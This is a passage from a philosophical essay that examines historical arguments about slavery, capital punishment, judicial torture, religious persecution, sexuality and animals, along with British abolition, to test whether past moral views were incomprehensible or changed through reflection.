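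Seneca's Stoicism helps to explain this. He writes that everyone is a slave to something, whether lust, greed, ambition or fear, and that the most disgraceful servitude is self-imposed. He treats rank as mere clothing. If the freedom that matters is inward, a slave can have it as easily as a consul, and legal freedom matters much less. Better information about slaves would not have moved Seneca, because he already believed what a modern reader would want to tell him. Someone would have had to persuade him of a claim about value, that it matters a great deal whether another person can sell you.

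The letter is therefore some evidence, though not decisive, against the view that factual error alone upheld ancient slavery. Seneca may have held another factual belief, that Roman society could not survive without slaves, and his wealth gave him a motive not to examine it closely.

### Gregory of Nyssa on the ownership of people

Three centuries after Seneca, Gregory of Nyssa made nearly the same observations in *In Ecclesiasten Homiliae*. He told his hearers that master and slave breathe the same air, see the same sun, and return to the same dust. But he went on to attack slave ownership itself, while Seneca had attacked only cruelty to slaves.

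Gregory draws part of his case from Genesis. God gave human beings authority over birds, fish and cattle, so anyone who claims to own people treats them as animals and exceeds that authority. Gregory also argues that no buyer could afford a person. The sale would have to include everything the person owns, and God gave humanity the whole earth, with its land, sea and islands. He mocks the bill of sale, asking what would prove that one human being was another's master if moths ate it or a drop of water washed away the ink. He adds that God himself does not enslave the free, so nobody else can claim the authority to do so.

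Most of Gregory's arguments presuppose scripture, but Bergadá (1990), in *Slavery criticism in the 'Homily IV on the Ecclesiastes'*, points out that his first requires only natural reason: nobody can own an equal, a member of the same species. Seneca could have used this argument, since he accepted that slaves and masters share one nature, but he did not accept that this rules out ownership. He and Gregory differed mainly on this value judgment, though Gregory's theology probably made it easier to accept.

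Huffmaster describes a dispute among scholars about how much Gregory wanted to change. Ilaria Ramelli holds that he meant his audience to hear an abolitionist sermon. Her opponents, chiefly Susanna Elm, see a rhetorical device at best and a slave owner's hypocrisy at worst. Huffmaster finds Ramelli's reading difficult to maintain because Gregory does not mention abolition. But a preacher can believe that a practice insults God without expecting it to end, so Gregory's silence does not show that he was insincere about ownership.

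On slavery, the texts support calling ancient thinkers "alien" only in the sense that they reached different verdicts. They count against the stronger claim that ancient people could not see why anyone would object, since Aristotle reported the objection and tried to answer it, and Seneca had to deny that he was making it. It is less certain whether sound argument could have led these men from their own commitments to abolition, but Aristotle's concessions and Seneca's belief in a common humanity were at least plausible starting points. There is no sign that they would have found a world without slaves worthless. When Aristotle described such a world, with shuttles that moved themselves, he did not suggest that masters would miss anything.

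### The missing testimony of slaves

All of these texts come from free men of high standing. The views of ancient slaves are mostly lost, and what survives usually came through someone else. Seneca says that slaves who had to keep silent at dinner talked about their masters elsewhere, but no one wrote down what they said. Phaedrus, a freed slave who wrote fables in Latin in the first century AD, claimed that slaves invented the fable because they did not dare to say openly what they thought. Epictetus, another former slave, became a famous Stoic teacher and, like Seneca, placed true freedom in the mind, so not everyone who had been a slave drew a political conclusion from the experience.

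Slave revolts are more informative about what people wanted, though the rebels left no writings. The Greek historian Diodorus wrote that rebels in Sicily in the 130s BC made a slave named Eunus their king, and that he kept captured armourers at work in chains. If this is true, some people who risked their lives to escape slavery were still willing to impose it on others. But Diodorus relied on hostile accounts, and a report of cruel rebels suited slaveholding readers.

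This gap distorts step 1 just as it does for language models trained on old books. People who ran away or saved for years to buy their freedom already knew, without Gregory's help, that slavery was an injury. Aristotle and Seneca remain good evidence of what educated slaveholders could understand, but their silence about abolition is poor evidence of what most people in the ancient world, including slaves, would have thought of it.

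### Damiens and Beccaria

On 5 January 1757 a servant named Robert-François Damiens stabbed Louis XV of France with a penknife and wounded him slightly. On 28 March, in a public square in Paris, executioners tore Damiens's flesh with red-hot pincers, burned the hand that had held the knife and poured molten lead and boiling oil into his wounds. They harnessed horses to his arms and legs, but the horses could not pull him apart until the executioners had cut through his joints. The judges modelled the sentence on that of François Ravaillac, who had murdered Henri IV in 1610. A large crowd came, and people rented windows for the view. The adventurer Casanova, who watched from one, wrote in his memoirs that the screams made him turn away and cover his ears, but that some of his companions never looked away.

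Seven years later Cesare Beccaria, a Milanese nobleman in his twenties, published *On Crimes and Punishments*. He began from the purpose of punishment. It cannot undo a crime, so it can only prevent the offender from doing more harm and deter other people. Any suffering beyond what this requires is useless, and Beccaria called useless punishment tyranny. A penalty deters when a potential offender expects to lose more by the crime than to gain. In modern notation the condition is

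p × S > G,

where p is the probability of punishment, S its severity and G the gain from the crime. Suppose the gain is worth 10 units. If courts punish one offender in ten, the penalty must cost the offender more than 100 units, but if they punish one in two, anything above 20 will do. Beccaria accordingly wanted punishment to be certain and prompt, and thought that it could then be mild. He added that cruelty loses its effect, since people get used to it. After a century of savage executions, breaking on the wheel frightens them no more than prison once did.

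The same reasoning implies that penalties should rise with the harm that crimes do to society. If the law punishes both robbery and murder with death, a robber who kills the only witness faces no greater penalty and is less likely to be caught.

Beccaria had two arguments against the death penalty. He held that the state's right to punish comes from the small portions of liberty that people gave up in order to live together in safety, and that nobody would have given others the right to kill them. He also thought execution deterred people less than lifelong forced labour, because the length of a punishment impresses people more than its intensity. An execution is soon over, while a convict who labours for life remains an example to others. He allowed exceptions, such as a prisoner whose survival endangered the nation. Otherwise he wanted to replace death with what he called perpetual slavery,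 in which the convict would work like a beast of burden, a punishment many of his admirers today would find appalling.

Beccaria's opponents understood him well enough. In 1767 the French jurist Pierre-François Muyart de Vouglans published a refutation of his work that also defended torture in criminal trials. Muyart claimed that for each innocent person who gave in to torture, one could cite a million cases in which atrocious crimes would have gone unpunished without it. Much of his disagreement with Beccaria was about facts, as was Cassius's with the senators who pleaded for mercy.

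### Kant's reply on capital punishment

Immanuel Kant disagreed with Beccaria about what justifies punishment. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that a court may punish people only because they have committed a crime. If it punishes them to deter others, it uses them merely as a means to someone else's benefit. Kant thought that punishment should equal the wrong, and that only death equals murder, because even the most miserable life is not comparable to death. He wrote that if the people of an island agreed to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in the prison, even though there would be no society left to protect.

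Kant dismissed Beccaria's argument about authority as sophistry. He replied that people are punished because they chose to do something punishable, not because they consented to the punishment. He also thought Beccaria had let affected compassion lead him astray.

Evidence about deterrence would settle whether the death penalty is justified for Beccaria, but not for Kant. Beccaria allowed for death where nothing else would deter, so he would have had to reconsider his opposition if executions prevented many murders. His style of argument is still in use. In *European and World Day against the Death Penalty, 10 October 2026* (2026), the European Union and Council of Europe state that the death penalty does not deter crime better than other sentences. Kant would have wanted the last murderer on the island to die even if executions prevented no murders. This is about as clear a difference in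 basic values as the old texts provide, and the two thinkers lived in the same century and had both reflected at length.

Yet Kant would not have defended the quartering of Damiens in Paris. He required that an execution be free of any mistreatment that would make the humanity of the condemned person into something abominable, and he listed quartering among the punishments that dishonour humanity itself. So Beccaria could condemn the sentence as useless suffering, and Kant as an insult to human dignity. Since people with very different basic values could reach the present verdict on public torture, it is less likely that the change required any one basic value to shift.

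The texts on capital punishment also show different moral conclusions but no sign of incomprehension. Kant knew the case for abolition and rejected it. He would have denied that any sound argument led from his principles to abolition, though some later Kantians have argued against the death penalty from his idea of human dignity. The sentence on Damiens is harder to classify, because a modern reader may struggle to see why anyone thought a slight wound to a king called for such a ceremony. But step 1 is about whether people of the time could have understood a modern reader, and Casanova's reaction suggests that at least some of the crowd could have. It is also unlikely that anyone would have thought a future without such ceremonies worthless.

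### Why judicial torture declined

Before Damiens's execution, officials also crushed his legs to make him name accomplices. European courts had for centuries used judicial torture to extract information or confessions as an ordinary part of criminal procedure. Beccaria attacked this practice in a passage that Liberty Fund's *Cesare Beccaria says that torture is cruel and barbaric* reproduces. He argued that nobody is a criminal until a court has found them guilty, so only the right of power could authorize a judge to punish someone whose guilt is still in doubt. If guilt is certain, he said, a confession is unnecessary. He added that torture acquits the strong and condemns the weak.

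The legal historian John Langbein called it a "fairy tale" that Beccaria and the French writer Voltaire persuaded Europe's rulers to abolish judicial torture, as historians used to believe. *The Painful Question* (2010) recalls his criticism in an examination of torture in Sweden. If the older account were right, it would strongly support step 2, the claim that reflection caused much of the change.

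Langbein traces judicial torture to the rules of evidence. After the Church withdrew its support from trial by ordeal in the thirteenth century, courts on the Continent needed another way to reach verdicts with certainty. For the gravest crimes they came to require full proof, which meant two eyewitnesses or a confession. Circumstantial evidence, however strong, was not enough, so a murderer who killed in secret and refused to confess could not be convicted. Friedman, in *The Origin of the Law of Torture*, quotes Langbein's judgement: "They had set the level of safeguard too high." The law therefore allowed judges who had half proof, such as one eyewitness or its equivalent in circumstantial evidence, to torture the suspect for a confession. Langbein (1978), in *Torture and Plea Bargaining*, drew a parallel with the United States, where he thought that elaborate trial safeguards had likewise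 pushed prosecutors into pressuring defendants to confess.

On his account, new penalties reduced the need for torture. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, states began to sentence serious offenders to forced labour, transportation or prison. The strict rules of proof applied only to the older penalties of death and mutilation, so judges could impose the new ones on any evidence that persuaded them. A court that strongly suspected a man of murder but lacked full proof could send him to the galleys without torturing him. Torture therefore declined well before governments abolished it.

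The chronology fits this account fairly well. Frederick II of Prussia restricted torture in 1740 and abolished it in the 1750s, before Beccaria had published anything. The arguments against torture were also very old. The Roman jurist Ulpian had warned that some people can endure any pain while others will say anything to escape it. Augustine lamented that judges torture innocent people to find out whether they are innocent. If educated Europeans had known these objections for more than a thousand years and kept torturing, the objections alone can't explain why they stopped.

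New rules of proof could make torture less useful, as Langbein argues, but they do not explain why rulers went on to forbid it when it was still occasionally useful to them. They also do not account for torture like that of Damiens, whose guilt was not in doubt and whose judges wanted the names of accomplices. France abolished the torture of suspects in 1780 but kept the torture of condemned prisoners for several more years. Other historians, including Lisa Silverman and Lynn Hunt, point to changes in how people thought about pain. Both argue that torture stopped making sense when Europeans no longer regarded pain as something that could reveal truth or redeem a sinner, and came to see it as an injury to an individual's body. Such a change would be closer to a change in values, though it need not have come from argument.

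Probably the new penalties made judicial torture easier to abolish, and writers like Beccaria helped make people want to abolish it. If so, the history only partly supports step 2. Someone had to reflect to work out that a court may act on strong circumstantial evidence, but they were reflecting on evidence, not on what suspects are owed.

### Executions and abolition today

The change in punishment is incomplete. Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026) records at least 2,707 executions in 17 countries in 2025, 78 percent more than in 2024 and the highest number Amnesty has recorded since 1981. The total excludes China, where Amnesty believes the state executes thousands of people a year but keeps the figures secret. Nearly half of the known executions were for drug offences. Afghanistan and Iran carried out at least 17 executions in public, and Saudi Arabia still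 beheads people.

Iran carried out at least 2,159 of the executions, more than twice its number in 2024. The recorded total for the rest of the world hardly changed, from 546 to 548, though Amnesty could not establish a figure for Iraq, which had executed at least 63 people the year before.

Over a longer period, though, the law has moved towards abolition. In 1977 only 16 countries had abolished the death penalty for all crimes, and by the end of 2025 there were 113. Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026) counts 145 that had abolished it in law or in practice. ABC News' *Lebanon abolishes death penalty in landmark parliament vote* (2026) reports that Lebanon's parliament replaced execution with life imprisonment and hard labour in August 2026. This is close to what Beccaria proposed. In November a committee of the United Nations General Assembly approved a call for a worldwide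 moratorium, and 133 countries voted in favour, according to Euronews' *133 países de la ONU votan a favor de la moratoria universal* (2026). But Israel's parliament passed a death penalty law for terrorists in March 2026, and Burkina Faso's government has adopted a draft bill to restore the penalty for treason and terrorism.

Step 1 compares past people with "the present view", but there is no single present view on capital punishment. Some governments today agree with Kant that murderers should be executed, though he would object to some of their methods. The figures also measure what states do, which may differ from what their citizens would think after reflection. Amnesty attributes Iran's surge largely to the government's desire to frighten its population, so the surge is little evidence of where reflection leads. The same caution applies to abolition, since a parliament can vote for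 it because of foreign pressure or party advantage as well as conviction.

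## What past thinkers wrote about religion, sexuality and animals

Religious persecution is a harder test of step 1 than slavery was. Its most capable defenders were not protecting their own wealth, and they reasoned from beliefs about heaven and hell that many people no longer hold. Most of their reasoning is still easy to follow because it starts from concern for other people.

### Augustine and the Donatists

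In 408 Augustine, bishop of Hippo in North Africa, replied to Vincentius, who led a small offshoot of the Donatists. The Donatists were Christians who had broken with the Catholic Church a century earlier in a quarrel over a bishop of Carthage. Emperors had since fined and exiled them, and Vincentius objected that nobody should force anyone else to be righteous.

In *Letter 93*, Augustine compared the use of force against Donatists to medicine. He argued that if a man delirious with fever runs towards his death, someone who ties him up is a better friend than someone who lets him run, even though the man will think him an enemy. Augustine likened other Donatists to people in a dangerous sleep. They admitted that the Catholics were right but could not bring themselves to leave their parents' church, and he thought that penalties would wake them. He wanted teaching to go with the penalties,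 since frightening people without instructing them might look like inexcusable tyranny.

Augustine had once thought that Christians should rely on argument alone, because force would fill the Church with people who only pretended to be Catholics. His colleagues changed his mind with examples. His own home town had been wholly Donatist, had turned Catholic out of fear of the emperors' laws, and now detested the schism. Converts elsewhere thanked God for the pressure. Some said they had known the truth for years but had put off acting on it, and others said they had believed false rumours about what Catholics did at the altar.

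Augustine revised his view after learning facts. This counts as reflection, but it took him away from the view most people hold today. His basic values hardly changed. He still wanted to save the Donatists, and changed only his belief about whether force would do it. The evidence for that belief was also poor, because people who have joined a church under threat of exile have good reason to tell its bishop they are grateful. Williams's doubt about beliefs produced by power also applies to these converts.

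### Aquinas on executing heretics

Augustine defended fines and exile for Donatists. Thomas Aquinas, the leading Catholic theologian of the thirteenth century, defended death for heretics, by whom he meant people who profess Christianity but stubbornly reject some of its doctrines. His argument in the *Summa Theologiae*, which New Advent's *Question 11. Heresy* gives in English, compares them with counterfeiters:

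1. Faith gives life to the soul, while money only supports life in this world.
2. So it is much worse to corrupt the faith than to forge money.
3. Rulers put forgers to death at once.
4. So they have even more reason to put convicted heretics to death.

Aquinas adds that the Church should first show mercy and warn the heretic twice. If he persists, the Church gives up hope of converting him and, to protect everyone else, hands him over to the secular court for execution. Aquinas quotes Jerome's remark that Arius, a priest whose teaching about Christ divided the fourth-century Church, was a single spark in Alexandria that nobody put out in time.

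Much of this follows from ordinary concern for others once one believes that heresy damns souls. Let D be the harm of executing a heretic, n the number of people he would otherwise be expected to lead to damnation, and L the loss when one person is damned. Someone who simply wants to prevent harm will favour execution if

n × L > D.

If damnation lasts forever, the harm of losing a soul has no upper limit, and even a one-in-a-million chance of losing one outweighs the heretic's life. Aquinas writes that eternal salvation takes precedence over temporal goods, and the good of many over the good of one, though he does not make this calculation. Modern governments have quarantined sick people against their will to prevent far smaller harms.

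Concern for others does not explain all of it, however. Aquinas thought that heretics deserved death for their sin, apart from any danger they posed. He also held that nobody should force Jews or pagans to become Christians, because belief has to be voluntary, but that rulers may force heretics to keep the faith they promised to hold. This distinction would make little sense if he had cared only about saving souls. It depends on how strongly he thought a promise to God binds people, and that looks like a basic value that many modern readers do not share.

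### The replies of Castellio and Bayle

In October 1553 the Protestant city of Geneva burned Michael Servetus, a Spanish doctor who denied the Trinity, after a trial in which the reformer John Calvin played the leading part. A few months later Sebastian Castellio, a French Protestant scholar, published a protest, *About Heretics*, under a false name. Jews, Turks and Christians all agree, he writes, that robbers and traitors are evil and should die, but Christians cannot agree even among themselves about doctrines such as baptism, free will and the Lord's Supper. He argues that if the truth about these doctrines were obvious, Christians would agree about it as readily as they agree that there is one God. Castellio was not a liberal in the modern sense, because he also thought that atheists deserved abhorrence.

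Doubt alone does not defeat the case for execution. If L is unlimited, a ruler who is only 10 percent sure that Servetus's teaching damns people still has reason to burn him, unless burning him might also cause souls to be lost. Castellio gives a reason to think it might when he asks who would want to be a Christian after seeing Christians burn people who call on Christ from the flames.

Calvin answered that on Castellio's reasoning nobody could know anything, even that God exists. He also denied that his position allowed Catholics to persecute Protestants, because the Protestants were right. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant refugee in Rotterdam, thought this last argument was the central mistake. After Bayle published an attack on a Catholic historian, French authorities could not catch him, so they imprisoned his brother Jacob, who died in his cell in November 1685. Weeks earlier, Louis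 XIV had revoked the Edict of Nantes, the law that protected French Protestants. The archbishop of Paris then had Augustine's writings against the Donatists reissued to justify the king's policy, nearly thirteen centuries after Augustine wrote to Vincentius.

Bayle, in *A Philosophical Commentary on These Words of the Gospel, Luke 14.23*, discussed the verse that Augustine had quoted, in which a host tells his servant to compel people to come to his feast. He argued that, whatever the words mean, Christ cannot have commanded something that reason shows to be wrong. His main argument, based on reciprocity, was that every church believes it is the true one, so if the true church may persecute, all of them will, and the strong will oppress the weak "in good conscience". He added that God must have foreseen that Christians would disagree, so a command to persecute would have been a command to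 fight without end.

Bayle also argued that forcing people to act against what they sincerely take to be God's will makes them sin, and he thought no wrong was greater. In his view, God asks only that people search honestly for the truth and follow what they find, so an honest mistake has the same rights as a correct belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, Bayle did not rely mainly on the claim that force cannot change belief, because he knew how Augustine had answered it.

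If sincerity excuses error, as Bayle argued, then a sincere persecutor does nothing wrong. Bayle replied that few persecutors have searched honestly for the truth, that persecution stirs up hatred in the people who carry it out, and that society must in any case keep persecutors from power because they are dangerous. The last reply is the most convincing, but Aquinas could have given it too, since he also wanted to restrain dangerous people. To distinguish his position from Aquinas's, Bayle needs something like Castellio's contrast between the harm a persecutor does, which everyone can see, and the harm in a heresy, which only someone who already accepts a disputed doctrine can see.

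Both men argued as Christians to other Christians, so persecutors could plausibly have moved from their own commitments to toleration without losing their faith. It is less clear whether these arguments caused the change. Castellio's direct reply to Calvin contains his best-known line, that killing a man is not defending a doctrine but killing a man. But censorship kept the reply out of print until 1612, as Musée protestant's *Sébastien Castellion (1515-1563)* records. In *Advice to a Desolate France*, a 1562 pamphlet since translated into English (Castellio, 2016), he urged both sides in the French religious war to stop forcing consciences. Geneva's church council ordered the copies it could find destroyed, and only four are now known. The Edict of Nantes came in 1598, after almost forty years of civil war in France, and exhaustion probably did more to bring it about than anything Castellio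 wrote.

### Loss of faith and change of values

Many people today reject Aquinas's conclusion because they do not believe in damnation or in God. Whether God exists is a question of fact, so one could compare them with Fred, who asked for a different box once he learned where the diamond was. On this view, Aquinas would give up his conclusion if he lost his belief, and a modern atheist would accept the conclusion if she came to share that belief.

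The claim about the atheist is doubtful. In 1865 the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that he would not call a being good unless it was good in the sense he applied to people, and that if such a being could send him to hell for refusing, he would go. Mill was refusing to revere such a God, whether or not one existed. Many Christians still believe in hell but would be horrified to see a heretic burned. In 1965 the Catholic Church declared that people have a right to religious freedom, based on human dignity. McGrade (1999) observes that heresy, which Aquinas thought should be punished by death, is now a more or less serious candidate for a theological virtue in the liberal West. This change goes beyond correcting a belief about what happens to heretics.

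The claim about Aquinas also leaves something out. He loved God for God's own sake, since he held that God is the final end of human life. If he had stopped believing, he would have lost what he cared about most, as if he had learned that his dearest friend had never existed. No one would have argued him out of loving such a friend, but he would have had to build his life around other things. His students' students would never have believed, so they would not have felt the loss.

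So a factual correction can lead, over several generations, to a change in what people value for its own sake. This makes hypotheses R and C harder to separate than the odds formula suggests. But the later part of this change comes more from upbringing than from reflection. Most children who grow up without religion have not considered worshipping God and decided against it.

### Sex in Athens, Königsberg and London

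Aquinas also held that God intended sex for procreation, and he ranked sexual acts "against nature", including sex between men, as graver than rape. He argued that rape injures another person, but unnatural acts injure God, the author of nature. This may be the hardest argument in these old texts for a secular reader to find compelling.

Classical Athenians judged sex by the partners' rank and the role each took. An adult male citizen could pursue women, slaves or youths without disgrace, but taking the passive role was shameful for him because Athenians thought it fit for women and slaves. A law quoted by the orator Aeschines prescribed fifty lashes for a slave who courted a free boy. In the 340s BC Aeschines prosecuted a politician named Timarchus on the ground that he had sold his body when young, which barred a citizen from addressing the assembly. Aeschines said openly that he had pursued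 youths himself, and he saw nothing wrong in it. Most people today would condemn many of these relationships because the youths were too young or the slaves could not refuse. An Athenian would be puzzled that the differences in rank he cared about hardly matter now, and that two men of equal standing can marry.

In the mid-1780s, two major philosophers reached opposite conclusions about sex between people of the same sex. Kant's view survives in students' notes on his lectures at Königsberg, dated 1784–85. He taught that in sexual desire one person treats another as a thing to enjoy, and that only marriage makes this permissible, because each spouse surrenders wholly to the other and gains the other in return. He classed sex between people of the same sex and sex with animals together as crimes against nature that degrade human beings below the animals. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he allowed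 no exceptions to the prohibition on such acts and proposed castration as the penalty for pederasty, a word that writers of the time used for sex between males.

Kant ruled out same-sex marriage only by appealing to the purposes of nature. The rest of his account of marriage does not exclude same-sex couples, since two men could surrender to each other as completely as a husband and wife, and he did not require spouses to have or want children. Some recent Kantians have dropped the appeal to nature and used the rest of his account to defend same-sex marriage. Kant may therefore have been able to reach today's view from his own commitments, though he showed no sign of trying to.

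The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that laws should be judged by the pleasure and pain they cause. Bentham (1978), in *Offences Against One's Self*, an essay that he wrote in about 1785 and never published, says that he had been tormenting himself for years to find a sufficient reason for the severity of European laws on sex between men. England hanged men for it. He could find no such reason. Both partners were willing, so the act caused pleasure and no pain, and nobody else had anything to fear from it. He then worked through the usual objections:

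- **It weakens men.** Montesquieu had suggested this, but Greek and Roman soldiers, among whom the practice was common, had a reputation for being stouter and braver than modern ones.
- **It reduces the population.** Less than a hundredth of men's sexual activity would be enough to keep up the numbers. If regard for population justified burning these men, Bentham added, monks ought to be "roasted alive by a slow fire".
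- **It deprives women of husbands.** Men would still marry for children, family alliances and lifelong company, and ancient writers who pursued boys usually wrote far more about women.

Bentham concluded that the real motive for punishing sex between men was disgust. He felt it himself, and his essay is full of words like "abomination" and "depraved". But he reasoned that a man who loves carrion does no harm to someone who can eat fresh meat. He remarked that James I hated both Anabaptists and tobacco, and burned an Anabaptist but could only write a book against the smokers. If disgust were enough to justify punishment, Bentham argued, a Protestant who wanted men burned for having sex with men could not condemn the Portuguese for burning Jews.

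Bentham saw a difficulty here. On his principle, the pain of people who are disgusted counts as a harm, and so does the loss of any pleasure they would have taken in watching the punishment. With enough such people, these harms could in theory outweigh the harm to one victim. He answered that the disgust rests on prejudice, which better arguments can reduce, and that if the law gratified it, there would be no clear point at which to stop. The answer is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion depend on how easily people can get over their disgust. The principle that nobody may punish the innocent to please a crowd is a firmer defence of the same conclusion, and someone who holds it might well have taken it from Kant.

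Kant and Bentham disagreed mainly about basic values. Kant would have condemned sex between men even if it were proven harmless, whereas Bentham would have reconsidered his view if it were proven very harmful. Both had thought hard, in the same decade and with much the same information. Their disagreement supports the claim in step 3 that reflection can lead people to views others find abhorrent, but it also suggests that the conclusions people reach depend a good deal on the values they start with.

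Bentham's essay also cannot explain why so many people later came to agree with him, as surveys on same-sex marriage show, because it first appeared in 1978, eleven years after England and Wales had stopped prosecuting most men for having sex with each other in private. Similar arguments did circulate in his lifetime, and France left sodomy out of its criminal code in 1791. Even Bentham would have found part of the present view strange, because he was sure that an attachment between two men could not last and so could never serve the purposes of a marriage.

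### The old case against eating animals

Some of the earliest arguments for sparing animals come from India. The *Acaranga Sutra*, one of the oldest Jain scriptures, forbids violence against any living creature and teaches that other creatures dislike pain just as people do. In the third century BC the Buddhist emperor Ashoka announced in a rock edict that his kitchens, which had once killed many thousands of animals a day, now killed three (two peacocks and a deer) and would in time kill none.

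Greek tradition traced the refusal of meat to Pythagoras, who taught that human souls are reborn in animals. Plutarch, writing around AD 100, thought that eating meat, rather than refusing it, needed justifying. He wrote that the earliest people might have killed animals out of hunger, but his contemporaries had plenty of other food and killed them for flavour. He challenged anyone who claimed that humans were naturally meant to eat flesh to try killing an ox with their own teeth. He also complained that people deprive an animal of light and of its natural lifespan for a little meat.

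Plutarch was not certain about rebirth and argued that he did not need to be. He gave the example of a soldier in a night battle who is about to stab a fallen man in armour when somebody calls out that it may be his own son. The soldier should hold back even if the warning is probably wrong, because sparing an enemy is a much smaller mistake than killing one's own child. The case for burning heretics also holds that a small chance of a terrible loss outweighs a certain but lesser harm. Because this form of argument can save lives as well as take them, it cannot be what a modern reader objects to in Aquinas.

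Two centuries later the philosopher Porphyry addressed *On Abstinence from Animal Food* to Firmus Castricius, a friend who had gone back to eating meat. The Stoics had argued that justice holds only among beings with reason. In the third book Porphyry replied that animals communicate, remember and learn, so they have some share of reason and people owe them justice. In the fourth he answered opponents who said that no wise man and no nation had ever given up meat, citing the Brahmans of India among his counterexamples. Some of his motives were unlike those of a modern vegetarian, since Press (2020) finds a constant concern with purity and piety alongside the argument about justice. Porphyry wrote for people who wanted to live as philosophers, and he did not expect soldiers or athletes to follow him.

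Aquinas accepted the Stoic conclusion. He wrote that plants exist for animals and animals for human beings, so a man who kills his neighbour's ox wrongs the neighbour and not the ox. He thought cruelty to animals was bad mainly because it may teach people to be cruel to one another. Kant agreed, and in the same lectures in which he condemned same-sex acts, he said that a man who shoots a faithful dog once it is too old to work breaks no duty to the dog, but damages his own kindness, which he owes to other people. If this were the only thing wrong with cruelty to animals, there would be nothing wrong with it when it could not affect how a person treats other people, which is hard to believe.

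In a footnote published in 1789, Bentham rejected excluding animals from moral concern because they lack reason. He argued that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn child, and that the question is "Can they suffer?", not whether they can reason or talk. He hoped that the law would one day protect animals as it was beginning to protect slaves. Yet he saw nothing wrong with eating them, because he thought that they do not dread the future as people do and that a butcher usually gives them a quicker death than nature would.

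### Farmed animals today

The case for animals is therefore more than two thousand years old, and educated people in several civilisations knew it. Yet people now kill many more animals for food than they did even in 1961. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization counted roughly 83 billion land animals killed for meat in 2022, about nine in ten of them chickens, up from about 8 billion in 1961. The human population rose from 3 billion to 8 billion over the same period, so the number killed per person rose from fewer than three a year to about ten. Alison Mood and colleagues estimate that fish farms killed a further 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019.

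These figures don't measure what people believe about animals. Meat became cheaper and incomes rose. Laws against cruelty to animals hardly existed in Bentham's day, and many people who eat more chicken than their grandparents did would support stricter ones. But the figures do weaken any simple version of step 2, in which a good argument is enough to change a practice. This argument has had longer to work than the argument against slavery had, though experiments on teaching students about the ethics of meat suggest that it can have some effect.

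Bentham's view is now especially hard to reconcile with present practice. He approved of eating animals provided they are no worse off for it. Most chickens now live indoors in huge flocks and are killed at about six weeks old. They have been bred to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Someone who shares Bentham's values and learns these facts should reach a different verdict from his, as hypothesis C would predict, but most people who know them still buy chicken.

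Meat also makes step 4 easier to imagine. If people alive today would come to condemn eating meat after much more reflection, they are now in roughly the same position as a humane Roman slaveholder. Like Seneca, they have heard the argument, and many half agree with it. Only the verdict would be alien to them, since anyone who has felt sorry for an animal can understand the reasons for it.

### What past people would think we have lost

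In 1869 the historian W. E. H. Lecky described moral progress as a circle of concern that widens from the family to the class, the nation, all humanity and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer later took up the image in *The Expanding Circle*. People have also stopped caring about many things that their ancestors thought central to a good life. This makes present morality harder for someone from the past to understand than it would be if people had only extended their existing concern to more beings.

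Duties to the dead are an example. Examiners in classical Athens asked every man chosen as an archon, one of the city's chief magistrates, whether he had family tombs and where they were. In the *Analects*, a disciple tells Confucius that three years of mourning for a parent is too long and that one year would be enough. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating fine rice and wearing brocade after a year, and the disciple says yes. After the disciple leaves, Confucius calls him inhumane and says that every child spends its first three years in its parents' arms. Few people in Europe or America today visibly mourn for even one year. A Confucian would hardly describe their morality as his own extended to more people.

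Kant insisted on executing murderers, but honour and chastity mattered enough to him that he doubted the state could impose death for two kinds of killing. One was killing a fellow officer in a duel, and the other was a mother's killing of her newborn child to escape the disgrace of having borne it outside marriage. Kant wrote that such a child has slipped into the state like contraband goods, so the state can overlook its destruction. Readers today think the child matters morally and dismiss the disgrace. The first change fits the idea of a widening moral circle, but the second is the loss of a value, and a woman of Kant's time might have thought that it left people with no sense of shame.

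The loss of piety could have looked like the loss of almost everything valuable. A Roman slaveholder in a world without slaves, by contrast, would still have had his friends and his wine. Aquinas valued such things too, but he taught that only the sight of God can fully satisfy a human being. He would have thought that a healthy, peaceful and affectionate society in which nobody was saved had missed nearly everything that matters. Of the cases in these texts, this one comes closest to the sense of "alien" in which values lead to worthless results. But Aquinas's judgment depends on a factual belief, because if there is no God to see, the people of that society have missed nothing they could have had.

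How much reflection contributed to these losses is uncertain. In *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that people knew the arguments against duelling long before it ended. In his account, British gentlemen gave it up in the nineteenth century when it began to look ridiculous, partly because men of lower rank had started duelling too.

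## Why Britain turned against slavery

Britain's turn against slavery is the best-documented large change in moral views, so it is the best test of step 2, the claim that reflection caused much of the change. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried more than half of the captives taken across the Atlantic. By 1838, Parliament had banned the trade and ended slavery in most British colonies, and the navy was hunting other countries' slave ships. Historians agree on most of the events but disagree about the causes.

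### From a Quaker protest to emancipation

The first lasting opposition came from the Quakers, a Protestant group. In 1688, when many Quakers owned slaves, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest that asked fellow Quakers how they would like to be sold into slavery themselves. Local meetings passed it up to the highest meeting, which declined to judge the matter. In 1758 the Philadelphia yearly meeting began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it told local meetings to expel members who would not free their slaves.

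In 1772 an English court heard the case of James Somerset, an enslaved man whom Charles Stewart had brought over from America. Somerset had escaped, and Stewart had men seize him and lock him aboard a ship bound for Jamaica. The chief justice, Lord Mansfield, ruled that Stewart could not send him out of the country by force. Only explicit legislation could support something as odious as slavery, he said, and England had none. The ruling did not ban slavery, but the historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that people took it as a sign that English common law did not recognise slavery.

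Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783 without success. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to campaign for the trade's abolition. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that Manchester's petition of 1788 had 11,000 signatures, equal to a fifth of the town's population. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with some 390,000 names. War with revolutionary France and fear of radicals then stalled the campaign, and Parliament did not ban the British slave trade until 1807, when the Commons voted for the bill by 283 to 16.

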